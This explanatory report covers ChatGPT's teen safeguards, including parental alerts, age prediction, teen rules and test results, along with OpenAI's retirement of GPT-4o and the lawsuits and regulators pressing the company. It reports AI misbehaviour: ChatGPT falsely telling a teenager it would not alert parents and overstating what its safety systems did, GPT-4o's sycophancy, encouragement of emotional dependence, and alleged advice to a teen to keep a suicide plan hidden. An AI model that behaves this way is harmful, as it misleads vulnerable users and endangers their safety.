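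OpenAI gave the institute a simpler explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It added this requirement to its help page only after the tests. Both explanations fit the finding that old accounts produced alerts and new ones did not. The institute said that some new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts, which would count against OpenAI's explanation, but it did not say how many. The institute's theory about account history is therefore plausible but unproven.

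More worrying for parents, alerts were rare on the established accounts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, but on the account tested after the launch, the parent received only two alerts. The testers kept discussing suicide and eating disorders after the first alert on each subject, and no further alert came. Sending 251 alerts would have been excessive, but a parent could reasonably take the silence to mean the danger had passed.

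When OpenAI launched the alerts, it wrote that it was better to warn a parent unnecessarily "than to stay silent". The test results suggest that the actual threshold for an alert is much higher. Some caution by the reviewers is understandable, since every false alarm may damage a teenager's trust in both ChatGPT and the parent. The institute also reported that mental health apps designed for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures.

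### Alerts that reach an unsafe home

An alert that reaches a parent can also harm the teenager. One of the institute's invented teenagers, a 14-year-old called Amara, told ChatGPT that the abusive father she lived with would hurt her if it contacted him. No alert arrived, so the test did not show what OpenAI's reviewers would do in that situation.

OpenAI has some answers to this objection. The alert omits the conversation, so it does not reveal what the child said about a violent parent, or other secrets such as the child's sexuality. The reviewers may notice signs of abuse in the messages and decide against an alert, although OpenAI's help pages describe no exception for this. A teenager can also unlink a dangerous parent, but the parent then receives a notice, which may provoke the confrontation the teenager fears.

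Adults have a better option in Trusted Contact, which lets them choose who will hear about a crisis. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, for reviewers to contact when a teenager's messages suggest that home is unsafe.

Teenagers also need accurate information about how the alerts work. In one test in September 2026 using a 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it would not contact the parents, even though the accounts were linked and alerts were on. ChatGPT also made false statements about safety systems in the Enneking and Brooks cases, but those overstated what the systems did. A teenager who discloses suicidal thoughts because of that promise, and then sees a parent receive an alert, has good reason not to confide in ChatGPT or the parent again.

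### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI started introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Before age prediction, teenagers who claimed to be adults when they signed up got the adult version of ChatGPT, unless they linked their account to a parent's.

The age prediction system looks at how long an account has existed, what times of day it is usually active, how its use changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, also lists the general topics of conversation. No single signal proves much, so the system has to combine them. Algebra questions at four in the afternoon, for example, could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. OpenAI says the system applies the teenage settings when it is not confident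 about a user's age.

If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, that person can keep using ChatGPT with those restrictions or prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. After a successful check, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age.

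Defaulting to the teenage settings protects more children but restricts more adults. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If nearly all of them were adults, wrongly classifying 1 per cent of those adults as teenagers would affect almost 10 million people. OpenAI says the system "is not perfect", but it published no error rates with the January announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how it balances mistaking adults for teenagers against mistaking teenagers for adults.

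The institute tested whether the system detects teenagers who register as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts, during and after school hours, from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about middle-school coursework, puberty, summer camps and needing a lift from their parents. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen mode.

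A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns. Even so, no long-term pattern should outweigh a user's statement that she is 13, at least under a policy of choosing the safer settings when in doubt. A simple search for "13" would be unreliable because many adults mention children's ages in their chats, but ChatGPT had recognized that the number referred to the user. OpenAI apparently did not pass this information to the system that sets the account's protections, or did not give it enough weight.

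The data collection has also drawn criticism. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* objected that OpenAI described the selfie check as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition. Deleting the images quickly limits the damage from a leak, but for adults who don't want software studying their habits, the main way to opt out is to give another company a face scan or identity document. Adults can avoid the check by accepting the teenage settings, except in places such as Italy, where local law requires users to verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age*.

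### The plan to loosen limits for adults

OpenAI also wanted age prediction so it could relax the rules for adults. In October 2025, four weeks after arguing that teenagers' safety should come first, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health and could now safely relax most of those limits, though not for users in a crisis.

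The two positions are consistent. Altman had written in September that adults should get flirtatious talk if they asked for it, and separating the age groups makes different rules possible. But the timing was poor, because he announced the plan about two weeks after the parental controls launched, before OpenAI had a working system for telling adults from teenagers.

OpenAI did not allow adult content in December as planned. It was still preparing to do so when it introduced age prediction in January 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). The plan makes each mistake in age prediction more harmful, because a 14-year-old whom the system takes for an adult would miss the teenage safeguards and could also get erotica. Requiring proof of age for erotica, as Altman proposed, reduces that danger much more than relying on prediction alone, but it doesn't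 address the emotional attachment that adults may form to a chatbot that flirts with them.

### The under-18 rules

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and support, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations.

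ChatGPT should therefore take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, drugs and eating disorders, and when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The guidance on secrecy applies directly to ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam Raine not to leave a sign of his plan. If a teenager is in imminent danger, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

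The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, supported stronger precautions for young users but also said that adults should "thoroughly" supervise their experiences with AI. OpenAI's parental controls allow much less supervision than that, since parents see settings and occasional alerts but no conversations.

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the principles. ChatGPT should no longer use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The institute sent the same 168 prompts from a 13-year-old's and a 17-year-old's account before and after the change. Most replies barely changed. ChatGPT turned down romance, but when a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, it still answered "You don't have to stop talking to me". ChatGPT reliably suggested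 a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, but rarely did so when the risk was attachment to ChatGPT itself.

The rule on secrets failed in one serious case. A tester posing as a 13-year-old described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell no one. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but also recommended talking to an adult. Removing them could have left ChatGPT less able to recognise the next warning sign, although forgetting an embarrassing remark on request is normally good for privacy.

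### The teen mode of August 2026

OpenAI combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026 while facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, according to ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the mode starts automatically for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18, so teenagers get some protection even if their parents have never heard of the controls. Much of the launch concerned schoolwork, including a study mode that guides pupils instead of giving answers. ChatGPT for Teens also reminds users to take breaks and reminds them that ChatGPT is an AI, which MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) describes as a way to discourage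 relationships with it.

Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so a teenager who often starts new chats could use ChatGPT all evening without a reminder.

Testers also sent ChatGPT 201 prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch and compared the replies. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that a reply to any of these prompts should offer crisis resources.

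| Replies that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any of the resources counted | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The increase in the fourth row is valuable because an adult in the house can help in ways a hotline can't. But the fall in urgent wording matters when a teenager needs help within minutes. After the launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77 per cent of its replies about suicide and self-harm, down from 88 per cent. The share offering some resource stayed at 88 per cent.

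The teen mode may not have caused these changes. The institute ran the two rounds weeks apart and acknowledged that any change to the underlying model in between could have affected the results. It also did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. The table is better evidence that ChatGPT's referrals still had gaps in September 2026 than that the teen mode caused those gaps.

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Almost every reply to these prompts had contained one before, and only 13 per cent did afterwards. Many of the lost questions were safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment, which clinicians ask to judge how urgent the danger is. The plaintiffs have attacked follow-up questions as a way to keep people talking, but ChatGPT kept inviting teenagers to continue the conversation, so the change was roughly the reverse of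 what both the plaintiffs and the clinicians would want.

The results on dangerous information were much better. The institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and its clinical reviewers judged much of the crisis advice sound. A year earlier, before the parental controls, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate had posed as vulnerable teenagers and classified more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The two groups used different prompts and standards, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT improved. Tests by Common Sense Media in November 2025, between the two studies, fit the same trend. The group credited chatbot companies with necessary improvements in suicide prevention but found that ChatGPT and three rivals handled conditions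 such as anxiety, mania and eating disorders badly.

The institute nevertheless rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to bar teenagers until independent tests confirm that the safeguards work. It has no obvious motive to exaggerate, since its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. But the rating depends on the institute's own strict standard, which requires ChatGPT to detect at least 95 per cent of crises in the most serious categories.

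A ban could also leave some teenagers less protected, because those who registered as adults to get around it would lose the filter and the alerts. OpenAI would have to enforce the ban with the same age prediction that failed to identify users who said they were 13. The institute proposes treating everyone as under age until they prove otherwise. That would stop teenagers from simply registering as adults, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to show a face or an identity document to keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI could instead fix the alerts and act when a user says she is 13, which would intrude much less on adults' privacy without excluding anyone.

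## Why did OpenAI remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT?

OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and because its newer models could match the warmth people liked. Officials also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from February 2026. Cost and the lawsuits may also have influenced the decision, but the evidence for both is circumstantial.

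### The first removal and the return

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period. Old chats reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. According to Wu, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

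Complaints soon filled a Reddit thread where Sam Altman was answering questions about GPT-5. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some subscribers cancelled. On 8 August Altman replied that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Four days later he restored it by default on every paid plan and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. People on the free plan did not get it back.

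Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestreamed session with Altman in late October. He said some users loved the model but it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", and that paying adults would keep it, at least for now. On 18 November OpenAI told developers it would withdraw one version of GPT-4o from the API. A spokesperson said at the time that the company had no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

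### What OpenAI withdrew in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 models the same day. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default model.

The retirement covered only the model that writes text in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's voice and image features use a similar base model, and OpenAI told users in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that neither would change. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose.

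Developers could also still use three older copies of GPT-4o from 2024 through the API, but not the version that ChatGPT's users knew best. OpenAI shut down that version, chatgpt-4o-latest, on 17 February, four days after it retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the later improvements to a permanent, dated copy, but Wu found that it never released one. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user objected that the older copies did not behave like chatgpt-4o-latest.

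The dates in the table come from OpenAI's release notes and from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its record of models withdrawn from the API.

| Model | Service | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final removal | ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
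| o3 | ChatGPT | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o, copy of May 2024 | API | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| GPT-4o, last two copies | API | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 92 days |

Fifteen days does not seem like "plenty of notice". OpenAI later gave users of o3, a reasoning model with a much smaller following, six times as long.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said it had used that feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust how warm and enthusiastic replies are. Because these options were now available and nearly all use was on GPT-5.2, OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

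OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in the announcement or say that GPT-4o had harmed anyone. It came closest in a help page, *What to expect when models change*, which describes model changes in general as part of its work on "safety, quality, and performance". There, OpenAI also acknowledged that losing a familiar model could be hard for someone who had relied on it in "stressful moments", and pointed to crisis support. That is unusual advice for a software update and suggests that OpenAI expected some users to take the news badly.

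By January 2026, OpenAI was attributing the removal to low demand and better replacements. It had earlier been more candid about the model's problems. In August 2025 it wrote that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or dependency, and in October Altman spoke of harm.

### How many people is 0.1 per cent?

OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1 per cent figure represented. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. That estimate is too low, because ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Each used it on at least one day of the week, so it averaged at least about 129 million users a day, and 0.1 per cent of that is 129,000. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of weekly users, the number would be about 900,000. The Journal's estimate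 of "hundreds of thousands" fits this range. The number of people who used GPT-4o over a month would have been higher, since not everyone opened it daily.

OpenAI also appears to have included free users in the total, which lowered the percentage because they could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), from the users' campaign to save the model, made this objection and called the figure "statistical gaslighting". The objection to counting free users is fair, although 2 per cent would still be a small minority.

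Subscribers also had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat, and most people never change a default. For example, before GPT-5, only 7 per cent of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, although those models were better at difficult problems, according to a post by Altman quoted by Willison (2025). Safety routing may also have discouraged some of GPT-4o's users. The 0.1 per cent figure therefore shows that the removal would affect few people directly, but it is much weaker evidence of whether those people found GPT-5.2 an adequate replacement.

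### Routine retirement or lower costs?

OpenAI retires models often. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after launching it. In May it announced the end of o3 and GPT-4.5, citing their limited use. The models it retired alongside GPT-4o included the original GPT-5, which was more than a year newer. Altman had said in August 2025 that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed. This record would be enough to explain the removal of an ordinary model.

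But OpenAI treated GPT-4o as a special case. It wrote in its announcement that GPT-4o "deserves special context", and To Vima reports that staff worked out beforehand how to break the news respectfully. A routine retirement also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave users who were so attached to the model only 15 days' notice.

OpenAI has not given cost as a reason for removing GPT-4o, and the case that it was one rests mostly on inference. In November 2025, OpenAI charged developers $2.50 per million tokens (pieces of words) for text they sent to GPT-4o, twice the price for GPT-5.1. The two models' prices for the text they wrote were the same. VentureBeat argued that this gave OpenAI less reason to keep the older model. But prices are only a rough guide to what a model costs to run, and OpenAI kept selling older copies of GPT-4o to developers. Ending the ChatGPT version for developers as well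 as in ChatGPT would have saved more than ending it in ChatGPT alone, and OpenAI did both within four days in February 2026. The timing suggests that it planned the two withdrawals together, but it has not said so.

### Legal risk and a model that was hard to fix

Legal liability gave OpenAI an obvious motive to retire GPT-4o. It announced the retirement the day before a judge heard arguments on coordinating the California cases. Withdrawing the model would limit new claims, though not undo those already filed, and lawsuits over new injuries would have been harder to defend because OpenAI had been warned about the model repeatedly. Jay Edelson and other plaintiffs' lawyers say their lawsuits forced the decision, but none of them has published a document or named a witness that shows this. OpenAI also left GPT-4o available to developers and, for a time, to business customers, which a company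 worried only about liability might not have done.

The Journal provides better evidence that OpenAI considered the model unsafe. It reported that, according to people briefed on the decision, officials were scrapping GPT-4o partly because its harmful effects were difficult to contain, and they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The sources are anonymous and their account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than an internal document, but it agrees with what Altman had said publicly in October. One OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name Roon, went further in November, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoping it would "die soon". VentureBeat reported that he later apologised for the wording but not for the argument.

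GPT-4o's training helps explain why OpenAI struggled to make it less sycophantic. People involved told the Journal that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the answers users preferred. When OpenAI withdrew the extreme update of April 2025, it went back to a March version that was still sycophantic. OpenAI could have kept retraining GPT-4o until it challenged users more often, but the model's admirers valued its readiness to affirm them and would probably have noticed that it had in effect become a different model.

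Keeman and Keeman also found that GPT-4o was unpredictable. It averaged 8.4 out of 10 for recognising a crisis, close to GPT-5-mini's 9.2, but its scores varied about twice as much. In the early messages of a scripted conversation with a minor who was self-harming, it scored only 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8 in that conversation. Lapses like this are the most likely to hurt someone, and an average can hide them. Keeman and Keeman tested both models through the API, not in ChatGPT.

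OpenAI probably removed GPT-4o for a combination of these reasons. It had wanted to remove the model since August 2025, and its concern about harm gave it a reason to try again. Because usage was low, the removal would affect only a small share of users, and OpenAI could offer them newer models instead. Without the company's internal records, it is uncertain how much the lawsuits contributed.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o from OpenAI's API says little about why the company removed the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave only three for the last API copies of GPT-4o. The short notice is weak evidence of a safety concern, because OpenAI's current list of withdrawals shows the same three months for GPT-4.1, which has caused no comparable controversy.

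### What users said they lost

The people who opposed the removal describe losing a working tool or a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks; some did both. One user called the loss "a huge blow to business". Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

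These posts came from only 381 accounts, and people perform for an audience on social media, so the percentages do not describe GPT-4o's users in general. Wu's larger collection covers eight months and 38 languages but still comes from 6,270 accounts, which posted almost ten times each on average. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, these were the most common, and a post could count under two of them:

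| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

The third row suggests that the way OpenAI made the change worsened the backlash. In Lai's sample, 52 per cent of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. The first group contained only 31 posts, and Lai treated the result as suggestive, without claiming that the loss of choice caused the protest. But the campaign said in its press release that the study proved that the revolt was "mathematically predictable" and that losing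 GPT-4o caused a "neurological" form of bereavement, although Lai analysed only text.

In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese- and English-speaking users, one person said they had "cried all morning". Some comments were less emotional, such as another person's complaint that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

The most serious objection to the retirement came from people who say GPT-4o kept them alive. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025 and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Nobody can tell from his account what another model would have written that night, but the same uncertainty affects the plaintiffs' claims. GPT-4o could also have helped Estrella and harmed someone else, because making people feel understood can steady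 them or deepen a delusion.

Before the removal, more than 20,000 people signed petitions against it, and campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions together. They also published a survey of 604 users, in which 47 per cent of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said their therapists viewed this positively. Supporters of the model ran the survey, and users were reporting their therapists' opinions, so it is better evidence of what committed users believe than of what clinicians think. The campaign's stronger argument was that some disabled and neurodivergent people had built daily routines around GPT-4o, and OpenAI's announcement offered them only the general style settings.

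### Clinicians on a sudden loss

Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist who runs a hospital in Connecticut, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that attachment to a chatbot did not surprise him, because people also become attached to cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist in California, said healthy people might cope well without GPT-4o, but others could grieve as they would for a friend. "They're losing their support system that they were relying upon," she said.

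Neither argued that OpenAI should keep the model. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on OpenAI's well-being council, told the Journal that GPT-4o "kept a lot of people glued to it" and that this could be harmful. OpenAI said it had consulted the council about supporting users who were attached to its models. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, gave the strongest warning, saying she feared the removal could lead to suicides, but she was also a devoted user with an AI companion.

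The studies of the backlash cannot show whether such fears came true, because they examined public posts and did not follow people after the removal. When a companion app called Soulmate closed, its users described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death, and some tried to recreate their companion elsewhere, according to an earlier study that Lai discusses. Some GPT-4o users also tried to recreate theirs. In February 2026 they were using the API to build their own versions, which would lack ChatGPT's newer protections.

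Therapists normally prepare clients for the end of treatment over several sessions, which is a good argument for giving users more than 15 days' notice. The opposing argument is that every extra week would have left vulnerable people with a model that OpenAI considered harder to make safe. OpenAI could have reduced both risks by announcing the date in November, when it already knew it would end developers' access to the same version. Users would then have had three months to adjust, without OpenAI keeping the model available any longer.

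Lai recommends planned endings of this kind, such as archives, optional access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. In October 2026, with the oldest API copy about to close, one supporter of the campaign went further. He proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but keep its training data and methods private, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. He argued that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to offer but too valuable to give away. Releasing the weights would satisfy the people who miss GPT-4o and relieve OpenAI of the cost of running it. But OpenAI could not undo the release, and it could no longer add safeguards or switch a suicidal user to another model.

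### Why did GPT-4o stay on sale after the first lawsuit?

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for 171 days after the Raines sued. Edelson argued that this was too slow, because in his view OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT "was killing people".

The timing of events in August 2025 makes the question more awkward for OpenAI. On 4 August it acknowledged GPT-4o's failings with delusion and dependency, on 7 August it removed the model, and on 8 August it agreed to bring it back. The people most likely to pay for GPT-4o and select it manually were those most attached to it, so the users who got it back probably included many of those at greatest risk. Plaintiffs can also point to a commercial motive, since some subscribers were cancelling and people inside the company credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The Keep4o campaign, which wants GPT-4o kept, also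 alleges a commercial motive, saying that Altman's reassurances in October were meant to keep subscribers paying through the holidays. The dates fit, but no evidence of that motive has emerged.

OpenAI could reply that the distress in August showed the danger of removing the model abruptly, and that it needed time to build a warmer replacement. It released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Meanwhile, it had started switching sensitive messages to models it considered safer. It could also argue that adults were entitled to choose a product most of them used without harm.

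These are reasonable grounds for a delay, but they are hard to reconcile with how the delay ended. If OpenAI kept GPT-4o so that people could adjust, it should have told them when it would remove the model. Instead, it said in November that it had no schedule, then gave them two weeks' notice in January. It could also have limited access from August to people who already relied on the model, so that nobody new became attached. A subscription also didn't prove that someone was an adult, and OpenAI introduced age prediction only in January 2026.

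The delay cannot have contributed to Adam Raine's death, which came four months before the first removal. It matters more in cases over later harm, where the plaintiffs will want OpenAI's internal discussions from August 2025 onwards. Those should show what the company knew about GPT-4o's risks when it decided to bring the model back and keep selling it.

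## Did the lawsuits cause the changes, and do the changes matter in court?

The lawsuits probably hastened OpenAI's protections for teenagers, but the company was already working on how ChatGPT handles users in distress before anyone sued, and regulators were pressing it during the same months. OpenAI has not fully met any of the eight demands that the Raines have asked a court to enforce. Under California law, plaintiffs cannot use later safety measures to prove that a company was negligent, but they can use them to show that its product was defective.

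### Suits and changes in order

| Month | Lawsuits | Changes to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raines sue (26th) | Break reminders (4th); GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which soon returns for paying users (7th) |
| September 2025 | – | Safety routing (by the 27th); parental controls (29th) |
| October 2025 | The Raines amend their complaint (22nd) | Updated GPT-5 (3rd) |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits (6th) | – |
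| December 2025 | The Adams and Soelberg estates sue (11th and 29th) | Rules for under-18s (18th) |
| January 2026 | – | Age prediction (20th) |
| February 2026 | A judge groups twelve cases (3rd) | GPT-4o removed (13th) |
| May 2026 | – | Trusted Contact (7th) |

OpenAI's busiest period of changes to ChatGPT began after the Raines sued. It launched parental controls 34 days after the suit and the updated GPT-5 four days after that. The seven suits filed in November came too late to have prompted either change.

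Some of the work had started before the Raine family sued. In its 4 August post introducing break reminders, OpenAI also said it was improving how ChatGPT detected distress and gathering advisers on mental health and young people. The post shows that the *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* is wrong to say that OpenAI "failed to even acknowledge the safety problems until this suit was filed".

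Parental controls are more likely to have resulted from the lawsuit. OpenAI had not mentioned them on 4 August, but Gizmodo reported that on the day the Raines sued, the company announced plans for parental controls and quick ways to reach a trusted contact. OpenAI may already have been planning both.

### Safety and growth inside OpenAI

The fullest account of OpenAI's reasons for the changes is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. All of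 this happened before the first suit.

The reporters also describe OpenAI putting usage ahead of a warning from its own staff. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company tested several versions on some users. They preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered people too much and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, then decided two days later to withdraw it. The company had no finished test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

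At the time, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was also not searching conversations for signs of self-harm. This fits the Raines' allegation that nobody acted when software flagged Adam's messages. By November 2025, OpenAI had begun searching for conversations that showed signs of self-harm.

The pressure for growth continued after the lawsuit. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The target shows that managers noticed the safety changes were hurting the business. It does not prove that OpenAI meant to weaken its safeguards, and a spokesperson said the company aimed to help users "thrive".

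Some of the employees spoke with OpenAI's approval and others spoke anonymously, so both groups may have had reasons to shape the story. Still, four employees described the HH usage results, and the reporters' account of the decision is specific enough for lawyers to check against internal records. At trial, the Raines would need those records or the employees' testimony, because a newspaper's account of what people said is generally hearsay.

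### Pressure from the press and regulators

Journalists and academics had raised concerns before any family sued. On 13 June, The New York Times (2025) reported on users' delusions, and in July Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* covered OpenAI and sycophancy. In late August, 44 state attorneys general warned OpenAI and other companies of "grave concerns" about children's safety with chatbots, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

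The attorneys general of California and Delaware followed with their own letter on 5 September. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and said their offices would enforce OpenAI's charitable duty to deploy AI safely. They had unusual power over the company because they were reviewing its plan to become a for-profit business, as MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) noted. Florida's attorney general later alleged that half of a $40 billion investment depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. In September, the two officials could still delay it, so they were probably a more immediate threat to OpenAI than damages in a single case.

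On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered several companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). It asked how the companies tested the chatbots, limited harm to young users and informed parents of the risks. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. OpenAI had already announced parental controls, so the inquiry cannot have prompted them, but it gave the company a reason to deliver them promptly.

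Five days later, Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee, hours after Altman published his plan to protect teenagers. The hearing may well have determined the date of the announcement, but that is little evidence of when OpenAI decided on the policy.

California was also considering new laws. LexisNexis (2025) reported in September that technology groups preferred SB 243, which would let people sue over harm from companion chatbots, to a broader bill, AB 1064. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October and vetoed AB 1064. Since 1 January 2026, SB 243 has required companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per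 violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, a definition that could well cover ChatGPT. OpenAI's first break reminders predate the law, but the reminders in its 2026 teen mode closely match it. Testers saw no reminders during a long session spread over several chats. If the law covers ChatGPT, a court may have to decide whether such a session counts as one continuing interaction.

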